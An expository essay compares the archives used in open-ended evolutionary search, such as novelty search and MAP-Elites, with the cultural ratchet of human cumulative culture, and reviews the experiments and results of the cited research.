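# Stepping-stone archives in open-ended search and the comparison with cumulative culture

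## The cultural ratchet, evolutionary search and the idea of stepping stones

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods that keep producing new and different solutions without a preset limit. Many of these methods keep a growing archive of past solutions, and some make new solutions by slightly altering the stored ones. They have sometimes solved problems on which direct optimization, which raises a single score step by step, gets stuck. A common explanation is that the archive holds stepping stones, intermediate solutions from which the search can reach later ones that often don't resemble them.

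Human groups do something that looks similar. A toolmaker usually starts from the tool her teachers used, changes it a little and leaves the changed version to others. Psychologists call this the cultural ratchet, and Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, argue that researchers studying culture and those studying artificial evolution have been talking about very similar things. The similarity is harder to check than to assert, partly because the two fields share so little vocabulary.

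### The ratchet

A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn one way but not slip back. The psychologist Michael Tomasello uses the word for how human practices change over generations, and *Cultural learning* (Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner, 1993) describes the process. Someone in a group begins a practice. Others learn it fairly faithfully, then alter it when they meet a new problem. The next learners, including children, learn the altered version and may alter it further. Each change stays in place until somebody makes another.

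Cumulative culture needs invention, but invention alone is not enough. A group of clever inventors who could not copy one another would keep making the same early discoveries. Tomasello and his co-authors stress faithful copying because it stops the group from losing what it already has.

Their example is the hammer. Hammerlike tools grew gradually more complex through prehistory, leading in the West to the steam-driven pile driver. Borg and colleagues give an example that includes the intermediate steps, though its history is imagined. People stand in the shallows and hit fish with a rock. Someone throws the rock instead. Someone ties a fibre to it to pull it back faster, and someone else uses several rocks on fibres to cover more water. Eventually a fisher joins the fibres into a rake or a net, and hitting the fish is no longer part of the method.

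Each step in that chain depends on the one before, since people wouldn't tie a line to a rock to retrieve it unless they were already throwing rocks. The fibre is first used to get the rock back and later to catch the fish, a change of use that biologists call exaptation. Meanwhile, a neighbouring group that started by hitting fish with a stick might arrive, by equally small steps, at a spear-thrower. By then neither group could easily adopt the other's method.

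Other animals have traditions. A Japanese macaque began washing potatoes, and others in her group took up the habit. Chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, fish for termites with sticks. Tomasello and his co-authors accept that animals learn these habits and that the habits persist across generations, but they see no ratchet in them. The habits spread patchily, with barely half of the macaques learning to wash potatoes in over four years, and individual chimpanzees often have their own technique. They also wrote that nobody had seen one animal's improvement become the starting point for the next.

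They explain this by how the young learn. A young macaque follows another into the water with a potato in its hand and works out the rest for itself. A young chimpanzee follows its mother to the termite mound, where sticks, holes and termites are all within reach. Her presence gives the youngster the chance to learn, but it does not copy her method. If she had found a better technique, it would probably die with her. The evidence for part of this explanation was thin in 1993. The three conceded that no one had systematically compared techniques within either group, so they relied on observers' impressions and on laboratory studies of imitation, whose results were mostly negative.

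Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2009) argue that chimpanzee traditions all lie inside a "zone of latent solutions", the behaviours that an individual of the species could invent without copying. Populations differ because they have settled on different behaviours from the same repertoire. When chimpanzees do copy, they attend mostly to the product and much less to the process that led to it. On this view, a young ape among termite-fishers reinvents termite fishing, with some help from others who draw its attention to the right objects.

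The strict claim that only humans accumulate improvements has since weakened. Borg and colleagues think it increasingly apparent that other species show some cumulative culture, although the evidence in apes comes from particular domains and often from highly structured learning settings. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius write that they know of no evidence of chimpanzee ratcheting beyond three-part tools. *Why Human Culture Never Stops Evolving*, a Neuroscience News article, reports a comparison of human culture with animal cultures and some forms of biological inheritance. The researchers find that neither cumulative change nor faithful transmission is unique to humans, and instead single out the open-ended scope of human variation.

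Other species may build one improvement on another, but only human culture seems to keep doing so indefinitely. A computer archive could therefore resemble a ratchet in the modest sense of keeping improvements and adding to them, and still fall well short of what human groups do.

### How evolutionary search works

Most of the archives discussed here belong to evolutionary algorithms, which are search procedures loosely modeled on natural selection. These algorithms work on candidate solutions, each a complete attempt at the problem in a form that a computer can alter, such as the list of numbers that sets a robot's controller. The candidates that an algorithm is working on at one time are called the population.

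*BR-NS* (2021), a paper on one variant of the method, gives a bare version of the loop. At generation *g*, the algorithm holds a population *P* of *μ* candidates. It copies them with small random changes, called mutations, to produce a set of offspring *O*. In the selection step, it compares all the candidates in *P* and *O* and keeps *μ* of them as the population of generation *g* + 1. The loop repeats for as many generations as computing resources allow.

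Selection needs a score, which usually comes from a fitness function that measures how close a candidate comes to the goal. For a robot that has to cross a room to a door, the function might measure the distance left when time runs out. Suppose one controller leaves the robot two metres short, and every small change to that controller leaves the robot further away. Selection then discards the mutants, and the search is stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is better than everything close to it but may be far worse than one elsewhere. The search can reach that better solution only through an unusually lucky mutation.

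### Deception

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that a search often gets stuck at a local optimum because of the fitness function itself, rather than bad luck. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, so to get free the victim must first push them together, which seems to make matters worse.

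If we treat the trap as a search problem, we can score each attempt by how far the fingers have moved outwards. Pulling scores slightly above zero, doing nothing scores zero, and pushing inwards scores below zero. A search that keeps the high scorers will therefore discard pushing inwards, the only move that leads to release, and stricter selection will discard it more reliably. Search problems like this are called deceptive because following the fitness function leads the search away from the goal.

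Lehman and Stanley define deception more loosely. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time, and they acknowledge that this departs from the older technical sense. In that sense, which goes back to David Goldberg's work in 1987, a problem is deceptive when small pieces of a genome fail to lead to the best overall solution once the algorithm combines them. The drawback of the looser definition is that it labels a failure without identifying the cause. As Lehman and Stanley grant, a search can also fail because its designers encoded the solutions badly or chose poor mutation settings. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it applies only when the score itself leads the search away from the objective, as in the finger trap.

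Researchers disagree about how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley cite some who think the field has overemphasized it and another who concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging. Lehman and Stanley themselves hold, as a rule of thumb, that more ambitious goals are more likely to be deceptive.

The inward push is a troublesome stepping stone because it earns no reward. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) gives a less artificial example. A simulated two-legged walker falls over on every early attempt. One controller may swing the legs better than another, but because both fall, they get nearly the same score for walking. Trainers have got round this by first hanging the walker from a string, so that a better swing raises the score.

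The string works because the trainers already knew that leg-swinging leads to walking. Lehman and Stanley object that this kind of graded training requires close knowledge of the problem, and that for an ambitious goal nobody may be able to list the steps beforehand. Other remedies protect variety. Under fitness sharing, for example, similar candidates compete mainly with one another, so an unusual candidate with a poor score survives longer. But the algorithm still relies on the same misleading score, and Lehman and Stanley doubt that this variety is enough where dead ends are everywhere. They proposed dropping the fitness function and rewarding candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. This method found its way through a deceptive maze in significantly fewer trials than a search that aimed at the exit.

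### The archive as record and as parent pool

If nobody can tell in advance which intermediate solutions will matter, it makes sense to keep many different ones. But people use the word "archive" for two arrangements that serve different purposes, and confusing them causes much of the imprecision in discussions of stepping stones.

In a search that rewards novelty, an archive can serve as a record of what has already been tried, against which new candidates are compared. In the algorithm of Lehman and Stanley's 2008 paper, a candidate whose behaviour is different enough from what came before enters a permanent archive. Each later candidate is scored by how far its behaviour lies from the most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. The highest scorers in the population reproduce, but the archived solutions do not. *BR-NS* proposes a way to estimate novelty without an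 archive, which is possible because this kind of search uses the archive only to measure novelty.

An archive can also supply the parents, as it usually does in quality-diversity algorithms, which aim for a collection of solutions that are both varied and good. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes how the algorithm picks individuals from the archive, alters them at random and adds the results to the archive if they are novel enough. *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity* (2019) compares an early method of this family, which chose parents from a population kept separate from the archive, with its successor MAP-Elites, which picks them at random from the archive itself. In a more recent algorithm, Dominated Novelty Search, the archive and the population are almost the same. *From Admission to Retention* (2026) explains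 that it pools the archive with the new offspring, ranks the pool and cuts it to a fixed size. The survivors form the new archive, from which the algorithm draws its next parents.

An archive in open-ended search can be a record of past solutions or a pool of parents for new ones. In a record-only archive, a solution that has dropped out of the population still discourages repeats but can have no further offspring. In a parent pool, a solution can sit unused for a long time and then become the ancestor of something important.

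Lehman and Stanley's 2008 paper shows how easily an archive used to measure novelty can be confused with one used as a source of parents. One passage describes a search that keeps its most novel discoveries and "jumps off" from them, which sounds like a parent pool. But the algorithm in the next section uses its archive to measure novelty and takes parents from the population.

In a cultural ratchet, later learners start from the improved version. An archive gives later solutions a similar start only if it supplies parents. A search with a record-only archive can still accumulate changes through unbroken descent within the population, while the archive pushes descendants away from what has already been explored.

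### What the comparison leaves open

Lehman and Stanley both dropped the fitness function and added an archive of past behaviours, so the success of their method does not show which change was responsible. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) report evidence from a few domains that novelty search generally does better with an archive than without one. They dispute the usual explanation, that the archive stops the search from returning to behaviours it has already explored. They argue that returning is often useful and that an archive can make it easier. On their account, a key effect of the archive is to correct uneven exploration caused by, among other things, a poor measure of behavioural difference. This benefit has little to do with storing stepping stones.

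A second doubt is whether an archive counts as culture. Borg and colleagues take a broad view of evolution, in which selection, reproduction and variation are enough whatever the material, so a computer archive qualifies. Cumulative culture also requires that traits pass between individuals by social learning and that the group keeps and modifies them, though researchers disagree about whether the changes must be improvements. A computer copies a stored solution exactly, so the slippage that Tomasello's ratchet prevents hardly arises. It is unclear whether that makes an archive a better ratchet or something different. An archive may also be unable to get past the limits its designers built into it, much as Tennie and colleagues think that apes cannot get past their zone of latent solutions.

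Another issue is controllability, meaning how far people can predict what such a search will produce, steer it, and stop or undo it. The argument for keeping varied solutions rests on the premise that nobody knows which ones will matter. If so, the results are hard to forecast. The premise still shapes current practice. Dominated Novelty Search chooses parents uniformly at random, and *From Admission to Retention* examines whether any information available before a solution first reproduces can identify the parents whose offspring will last. Results are also hard to undo, because by the time people decide that a stored solution was a mistake, it may already have descendants, and deleting it does not remove what they inherited.

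## Novelty search: an archive that records what has been tried

Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search as a replacement for the fitness function. It is a useful first case because its archive never supplies parents, so any benefit from the archive must come from something other than building on stored solutions.

### How the algorithm works

Before the search starts, its designer has to decide what counts as behaviour. The algorithm then gives each candidate a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what the candidate did. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor can be the coordinates where the robot stops. Two controllers with very different neural networks share a descriptor if both leave the robot at the same point.

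Lehman and Stanley use this overlap to answer the worry that a search for anything new would wander for ever. There are endless ways to build a controller, but the walls, physics and the robot's body limit what the robot can do.

The algorithm scores each candidate by how isolated its descriptor is. It finds the candidate's *k* nearest neighbours among the current population and the archive, and takes the mean distance to them:

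ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here *x* is the candidate, μ₁ is its nearest neighbour, μ₂ is the next nearest, and *dist* is the measure of difference the designer has chosen. Lehman and Stanley set *k* at 15. A candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive, and the most novel candidates reproduce.

Suppose behaviour is a single number, so every candidate is a point on a line. The archive holds points at 1, 2 and 3, *k* is 2, and we ignore the rest of the population. A newcomer at 2.5 has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 3, each 0.5 away, so its novelty is 0.5. A newcomer at 7 has its nearest neighbours at 3 and 2, which are 4 and 5 away, so its novelty is 4.5. If the threshold is 2, only the newcomer at 7 enters the archive.

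Adding 7 to the archive changes the scores of later candidates. A candidate at 6.5 would have scored 4 against the old archive, but it now scores 2 because it has a neighbour only 0.5 away. This pushes the search away from 7 almost as soon as it gets there.

The score does not depend on distance to any goal, so the newcomer at 7 would still score higher than the candidate at 2.5 even if the goal were at 0.

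The archive leaves out most of what the search tries. The threshold for entry usually changes during the search, as Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) explain in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*. The algorithm raises it when too many candidates have entered recently and lowers it when none have. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) uses novelty search to map the range of behaviour of a computing medium. Because the archive is incomplete, it keeps a separate database for later analysis, which does not influence the search.

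### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley built novelty search on NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations. Their main test was a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends that lie close to the goal. They compared three ways of scoring the robots, using the same NEAT settings for each. The fitness score rewarded stopping near the goal, the novelty score rewarded stopping somewhere new, and random scores served as a control. They ran each method 40 times on each of two maps. A run succeeded if any robot stopped within five units of the goal.

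On the medium map, the novelty and fitness searches succeeded every time. Novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, each a trial of one controller, and fitness search needed 56,334. The search with random scores succeeded in 21 runs.

On the hard map, the search has to pass through areas with much worse fitness before it can reach the goal. Novelty search solved this map in 39 of 40 runs, the fitness search in 3, and random selection in 4. Selecting for closeness to the goal therefore worked no better than selecting at random, and novelty search's success can't be explained by random selection alone.

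Lehman and Stanley also tested novelty search on a simulated two-legged walker because mazes may suit a method that spreads out. Walking is a harder task with a far larger space of behaviours. The robot has 15 seconds to walk as far as it can, and its controller receives only two signals, one from each foot, for contact with the ground. The fitness search rewarded distance from the start. Novelty search used the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second as its descriptor, so a robot could earn a high score by falling over in a new way.

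Across 50 runs, the best controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for the fitness search. Novelty search's best single gait covered 13.7 metres, about twice the fitness search's best of 6.8. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps.

This is a real advantage, but a smaller one than in the hard maze. Results varied widely between novelty runs, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres, and an average of four metres in 15 seconds is not skilled walking. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the novelty score was based on the robot's position at every second and the fitness score only on its start and finish. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this difference but argue that a fitness function could not have used the extra information without favouring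 a particular style of walking.

### Removing walls and changing the descriptor

Lehman and Stanley then looked for conditions in which novelty search would fail. They removed two walls from the hard map, so that a robot could leave the maze and travel into empty space. Novelty search solved this open map in 5 of 100 runs and the fitness search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference.

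A robot outside the maze can score as novel by stopping in a slightly different spot each time, without learning anything about walls. Novelty search apparently needs a task that limits what candidates can do. When the task does not limit them, Lehman and Stanley suggest adding a minimal criterion, a threshold that a candidate must pass before it can reproduce.

In the closed maze, recording the robot's position up to 200 times during a trial instead of once at the end expanded the descriptor to 400 numbers but did not significantly slow the search for the goal. The paper attributes this to NEAT, which tries small networks first. Chaotic wandering generally requires a large network, so the search finds simple, regular behaviour earlier.

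They also made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grid sizes, with 40 runs of each. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. With the worst, a four-by-four grid that distinguishes 16 behaviours, the search took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the usual number. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations, though that limit was twice the one in the original experiment.

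Novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley used fitness itself as the descriptor. With each robot described only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard map in 11 of 40 runs, which was still better than the fitness search but far short of the 39 it solved when robots were described by their final position. All the points at a given distance from the goal lie on a circle, so a robot in a dead end can have the same descriptor as one far away on the correct route. Once the search has found the dead end, the robot on the route no longer counts as new.

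A grid square merges only nearby places. A coarse descriptor is therefore fairly safe if it keeps distant behaviours apart, but it can hide a stepping stone if it merges them.

### What the record does for the search

In another test on the hard map, Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries, the size of the population. Once it was full, each new entry overwrote the oldest. The search solved the maze in all 40 runs, after an average of 38,324 evaluations. This was not significantly different from the average of 35,109 for the original runs that succeeded.

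Discarding old entries did not measurably hurt the search here, as it should have if later solutions grew out of archived ones. This archive is only a record, so removing an entry removes no possible ancestor, only a reason to avoid one part of the maze. Lehman and Stanley suggest that even this loss may be small, because the current population may no longer be able to reach the discarded behaviours. On this account, the archive mainly keeps the search from returning to behaviours it has already tried, and a short record is enough if the population has moved far enough away from them.

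This was one maze, however, and a small archive is not always enough. Salehi and colleagues built an artificial problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. They measured distance straight across the spiral, as novelty search normally would, and chose mutations that tended to push candidates outwards. Without an archive, a population of 30 got stuck around the outer edge.

With an unlimited archive, the population repeatedly moved outwards and back towards the centre, in swings that shrank over time, and eventually covered the whole line. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries failed, and consistent success required more than 1,000. Even the 200-entry archive was more than six times the size of the population, whereas Lehman and Stanley's limited archive was only as large as their population.

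The archive helped here by sending the search back, and the novelty formula explains how it can do this as well as push the search onwards. An area that has been searched heavily or recently has low novelty, so the population leaves it and is discouraged from returning. Over time, as other areas fill up, the one it left can become relatively sparse again, and candidates there start to score well.

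Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, compared novelty search with a method that has a much stronger bias against returning to behaviours already explored. This method rewards candidates whose behaviour falls beyond the outer boundary of everything explored so far and penalises those that fall inside it. They measured evolvability, defined as how much of the reachable behaviour space a candidate's mutated offspring cover, and how evenly. The tests included the hard maze and a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball.

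After the alternative method reached the borders of the space, it tended to favour candidates that stayed there, and evolvability fell. Under novelty search, evolvability rose and stayed high through 1,000 generations, long after the population had reached the borders. So an archive that strictly prevented any return to areas already explored would probably be worse than the one novelty search uses.

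The record also has to keep changing. Doncieux and colleagues ran novelty search, saved its population and archive as a reference set, and restarted the search from random candidates. Evolvability stayed low when they froze the reference set, but soon recovered when the algorithm kept updating it.

They argue that because the sparse areas keep shifting, a lineage lasts if it can keep jumping to them, which favours genes that produce varied offspring. The survivors under novelty search were young and behaved very differently from their parents. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (Gašperov and Đurasević, 2023) proposes a measure that also counts the evolvability of the offspring. This is closer to the idea of a stepping stone, which is valuable for what its descendants can reach.

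This constant movement can also be a weakness. Where good behaviour is fragile, as in walking, most mutations of a good controller make the walker fall. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that under novelty search a good walker may leave the population before it has produced enough offspring for one of them to succeed. This is their untested explanation for why some earlier studies found lower evolvability under novelty search than under fitness-based search. If they are right, novelty search is poor at the part of the ratchet that keeps a gain in use until someone improves on it.

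### Searching without an archive

Some researchers have dropped the archive. Gomes and colleagues compared three arrangements on six mazes, with 30 runs on each: no archive, an archive of the most novel candidates, and an archive that the algorithm filled at random. In the runs without an archive, the algorithm compared each candidate only with others in the current population.

The result depended on *k*. With no archive and *k* set at 5, the proportion of successful runs did not differ significantly from the best result with either kind of archive. As *k* grew, the version without an archive got worse, and comparing each candidate with the entire population gave the poorest results of all. The randomly filled archive was the best choice overall. It explored the mazes more evenly than the archive of novel candidates at every value of *k*, and it was less sensitive to *k*. The archive's growth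 rate did not significantly affect success.

The advantage of random entries over novel ones makes more sense if the archive is a sample of where the search has been than if it is a store of discoveries, because a random sample shows more accurately which areas are crowded. Doncieux and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of archive in their experiments, so the advantage may depend on the task.

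*BR-NS* keeps a record of past behaviours without an archive by using two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the algorithm trains the other to reproduce the first one's output on behaviours that the search has already visited. A behaviour is familiar if the two outputs match and probably new if they differ widely. The trained network's weights hold the record, but past solutions cannot be recovered from them.

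In a deceptive maze, this method and an ordinary archive both tracked visited areas well enough to prevent cycling, in which old behaviours keep becoming novel again. Cycling is a known risk when an archive is too small for the space it has to cover. A search may well need some record of where it has been, but the record does not have to contain solutions to build on.

### What novelty search samples

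Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that, in the long run, the method behaves like a uniform random search of the behaviour space. Such a search is hard to achieve because an algorithm cannot choose behaviours directly. It can alter only the genotype, in this case the neural network, and the relation between a network and the place where its robot stops is complicated.

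Random changes to a network don't spread the robots evenly over the maze. In tests by Doncieux and colleagues, random selection tended to keep candidates moving about within a small area. That fits the results on the hard map, where random selection succeeded in 4 runs and novelty search in 39.

The theory also helps explain the failure on the open map. Covering the space evenly is a good way to find a goal when useful behaviours make up a fair share of that space. Gomes and colleagues count a part of a maze as irrelevant if a robot need not cross it to reach the goal. By this measure, about 30% of their hard maze is irrelevant, compared with 99.5% of the reachable space in their open one. A search that covered the open map evenly would spend nearly all its trials on places that don't help it reach the goal.

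The theory describes what happens eventually, but a real search may stop well before then. On the coiled line, the population without an archive was still crowded around the outer edge after 1,000 generations. Evenness also depends on the designer's distance measure, so a search that is even by one measure can be very uneven by another.

### Whether the descriptor smuggles in the goal

In the maze, the goal is a location, and the descriptor records where each run stops. A search that keeps filling the maze with new stopping points will eventually put one at the goal. Lehman and Stanley may therefore have built the objective into the descriptor rather than abandoned it.

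*Agent Spaces* (2021) puts the objection more generally, arguing that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on the beliefs of the person who supplies the behaviour function. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) also notes that designers have to use their knowledge of the system and the task to tailor the behaviour space to the problem. Doncieux and colleagues point out that if the descriptor recorded only the direction a robot faces at the end of a trial, the robot could produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot, without ever exploring the maze.

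Lehman and Stanley accept that the novelty measure must fit the task and that it biases the search. But their maze experiment is good evidence against the stronger charge. Novelty search and fitness search both used the robot's stopping position. Only fitness search also used the goal's location, and it did far worse, so knowing where the goal is can't explain novelty search's success. The results with coarse grids are also evidence against the charge. With a two-by-two grid, every position in the goal's quarter of the maze has the same descriptor, so visiting all four quarters doesn't guarantee a solution. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently, though more slowly.

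The objection is still right that the designer decides which differences matter. This is less than telling the search where to go, but it has a large effect, since the drop from 39 successes to 11 came entirely from a change of descriptor. The need for this decision also limits the argument that novelty search avoids having to list the stepping stones in advance. A designer who can't name the intermediate steps in a maze may still know that position matters, but for a more ambitious goal, nobody may know which measurements would distinguish the important steps. Gomes and colleagues point to later work that derives descriptors automatically from a robot's sensor and motor readings. This reduces the reliance on human judgement, although someone still has to choose the sensors.

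Many researchers also add the goal back explicitly. Gomes and colleagues compared fitness alone and novelty alone with several ways of combining them. They solved the mazes significantly more often by adding the fitness and novelty scores with equal weight, or by treating the two as separate objectives, than with anything else they tried. With three-quarters of the weight on novelty, the sum was little better than novelty alone.

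## Quality-diversity: an archive that keeps the best of each kind

A search that rewards fitness and novelty together still makes very different candidates compete on one scale. Lehman and Stanley addressed this problem in 2011, when they wanted to evolve many kinds of virtual creature in a single run. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, retell their point that it is unhelpful to make butterflies and bacteria race against bears and badgers, because even the fastest bacterium will lose.

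Lehman and Stanley's solution, novelty search with local competition, gives every candidate two scores. The first is novelty, as before, and the second is how many of its 15 nearest neighbours in descriptor space it beats on fitness. A fast bacterium can therefore do well by beating other bacteria. The algorithm favours candidates that no rival beats on both scores. According to *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017), the first runs produced creatures ranging from slow, massive quadrupeds to fast, light, one-legged hoppers.

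*Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) notes that researchers generally count this as the first quality-diversity algorithm. The algorithm's archive is still a record, though, and the local fitness score does not affect which candidates enter it.

### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, is simpler and draws its parents from its archive. The designer chooses a fitness function and a few descriptors, then divides each descriptor into intervals. For a robot's body, fitness might be speed, and the descriptors might be height and weight. Ten intervals for each descriptor make a grid of 100 cells. Each cell is a niche that holds at most one solution, called its elite.

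The algorithm places some random solutions in their cells and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its elite.
2. Mutate the copy.
3. Evaluate the mutant, recording its fitness and its descriptors.
4. Find the cell that matches those descriptors. If the cell is empty, store the mutant there. If it is occupied, store the mutant only if it scores higher than the current elite, which the algorithm then deletes.

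Suppose there are two cells, A and B, and the only elite is in A, with a score of 5. Its first offspring has a different body, lands in B and scores 3. The algorithm keeps this offspring because B is empty. Later the algorithm picks the solution in B as a parent, and the new offspring lands in A with a score of 8, replacing the elite there. A hill climber, which holds one solution and accepts only changes that raise the score, would have discarded the solution that scored 3 and never reached the score of 8 by that route.

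This is an example of goal switching, in which a solution that evolved in one niche becomes the new best in another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches devoted to one cell at a time. Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of a few elites and found that their ancestors often came from distant parts of the grid.

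The 3 survived only because B was empty. If B had already held a 4, the algorithm would have deleted the 3, and the 8 might never have appeared. MAP-Elites protects a weak solution from better solutions of other kinds, but not from better ones of its own kind. It also keeps no copy of the solutions it replaces, so once the 8 replaces the 5 in cell A, the 5 can have no more offspring, even if some would have led to useful solutions.

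Still, this archive is closer to a ratchet than the one in novelty search. A walker stays in the archive until a better one lands in its cell, and it can keep producing offspring until then. If the scores are accurate, the best score in a cell can never fall. Mouret and Clune add that the search can't cycle between old and new areas, because there is no separate population to move around.

### Coverage and QD-score

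Researchers judge these archives mainly by two numbers. One is coverage, the share of cells that contain a solution. Ideally the total would include only cells that some solution could fill, since some combinations of height and weight may be impossible for a robot. Researchers usually don't know that total, so Mouret and Clune estimated it by counting every cell that at least one run of any method had filled.

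The QD-score, which later papers credit to Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, is the sum of the elites' fitness over all the filled cells:

QD-score = f(e₁) + f(e₂) + … + f(eₙ)

Here *eᵢ* is the elite of the *i*th filled cell and *f* is the fitness function. In the example, the score starts at 5, rises to 8 when the solution with fitness 3 fills cell B, and reaches 11 when the solution with fitness 8 replaces the one with fitness 5. Coverage rises from one half to one at the second step and stays there.

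A higher QD-score can come from better solutions or from more solutions. Ten elites scoring 1 add up to the same total as one elite scoring 10, so papers usually report coverage and the best single fitness as well. Fitness values also need to be positive, because filling an empty cell with a negative value would lower the total.

### Mouret and Clune's experiments

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on three problems. In one, a neural network takes input from an eight-pixel "retina" and must detect whether both halves contain a target pattern. Its fitness is the percentage of the 256 possible images it classifies correctly. The descriptors are the network's wiring cost and its modularity, the degree to which it divides into separate clusters. The algorithm starts with large cells and subdivides them until the grid measures 512 by 512.

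They compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for fitness, with novelty search with local competition, and with random sampling, giving each method 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. For the other three methods, they kept the best solution each run had ever produced in each cell.

MAP-Elites had significantly higher coverage, and its elites came closer to the best score known for their cells. It also found a better single solution than the algorithm that optimized only for performance (p < 10⁻⁷ for each comparison). Mouret and Clune think it did so because the retina problem is deceptive, which hurts a search that has no pressure towards variety.

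The evaluation budget is unclear. The main text gives 10,000 evaluations, which could fill at most 4% of the grid, but the listed settings imply about 20 million. Random sampling also covered more cells than novelty search with local competition. Mouret and Clune could not explain this and wanted to test more settings, so the settings they chose for that algorithm may partly explain why MAP-Elites outperformed it.

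The second problem was to design soft robots in a simulator, using up to 1,000 small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and stiff "bone". Fitness was the distance travelled in ten simulated seconds, and the descriptors were the proportion of bone and the proportion of the available space that the robot filled. One comparison algorithm selected for fitness alone, and the other selected for both fitness and diversity.

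MAP-Elites again had much better coverage (p < 0.002), but its best robot was not significantly faster than the other methods' best robots. When Mouret and Clune counted only the cells that each method had filled, MAP-Elites did worse (p < 0.01). It had spread its evaluations over far more cells, so each cell got fewer. Only 20 of the 30 planned runs had finished when they published.

The grid of elites showed how body and speed were related. Among robots that filled about 75% of the space, adding bone turned a fast, flexible creature resembling a rabbit into a slow one resembling a turtle with a heavy shell. The grid also contained an odd strip of fast robots only one cube wide, which benefited from a quirk of the simulator. MAP-Elites stores whatever scores well, even if it does so because of a flaw in the scoring.

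The third problem used a real robot arm with three motors joined by flexible tubes. The descriptor was the horizontal position of the arm's tip, in 64 intervals, and fitness was the tip's height. MAP-Elites found high positions across the whole range, while random sampling and a systematic grid search did badly in the parts that few combinations of angles can reach. Mouret and Clune thought these data were too preliminary for reliable statistics, and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions from any of the three experiments. Both simulated problems give strong evidence that MAP-Elites finds a greater variety of solutions, but only the retina problem gives evidence that it is also better at finding a single best solution.

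### Other ways to organise the archive

*Extract-QD Framework* (2025) describes MAP-Elites as the most widely used quality-diversity method. Much of the later work changes the rules for which solutions compete with each other in its archive.

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. If each descriptor is divided into five intervals, two descriptors give 25 cells and ten give nearly ten million. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) fixes the number of cells in advance instead. The program scatters many random points through the descriptor space and groups them around evenly spread centres. Each solution belongs to the cell with the nearest centre, and the rest of the algorithm works as before.

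This keeps the archive small, but the cells become very large as descriptors are added. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, point out that a small mutation then rarely moves an offspring into a new cell, which makes it harder to explore by building on stored solutions.

*Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) introduces CMA-ME, which changes how new solutions are generated. It combines the MAP-Elites grid with CMA-ES, an optimizer that adapts the size and direction of its mutations during the search. The paper keeps the grid fixed because the benefit of this adaptation would be hard to measure if the archive also changed shape.

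Unstructured archives have no grid. In one common version, the algorithm adds a new solution if its descriptor is more than a distance *l* from that of every stored solution. Otherwise, the new solution replaces its nearest neighbour only if it beats it on both fitness and novelty. The designer doesn't need to know the limits of the descriptor space beforehand, but the best value of *l* varies a great deal between tasks. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps the grid but periodically moves its boundaries to match where solutions have appeared.

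An unstructured archive also makes it easier to learn the descriptors automatically, because the learned space changes during the search and a grid drawn at the start would soon stop fitting it. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) compresses data about each robot's behaviour into a few numbers and uses those as the descriptor. In two experiments, this produced behaviours similar to those found with hand-made descriptors.

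*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues, 2025) also removes the distance threshold. It scores each solution by its average distance to the *k* nearest solutions that are fitter than it, and keeps those with the highest scores. It always keeps a solution if no other is fitter.

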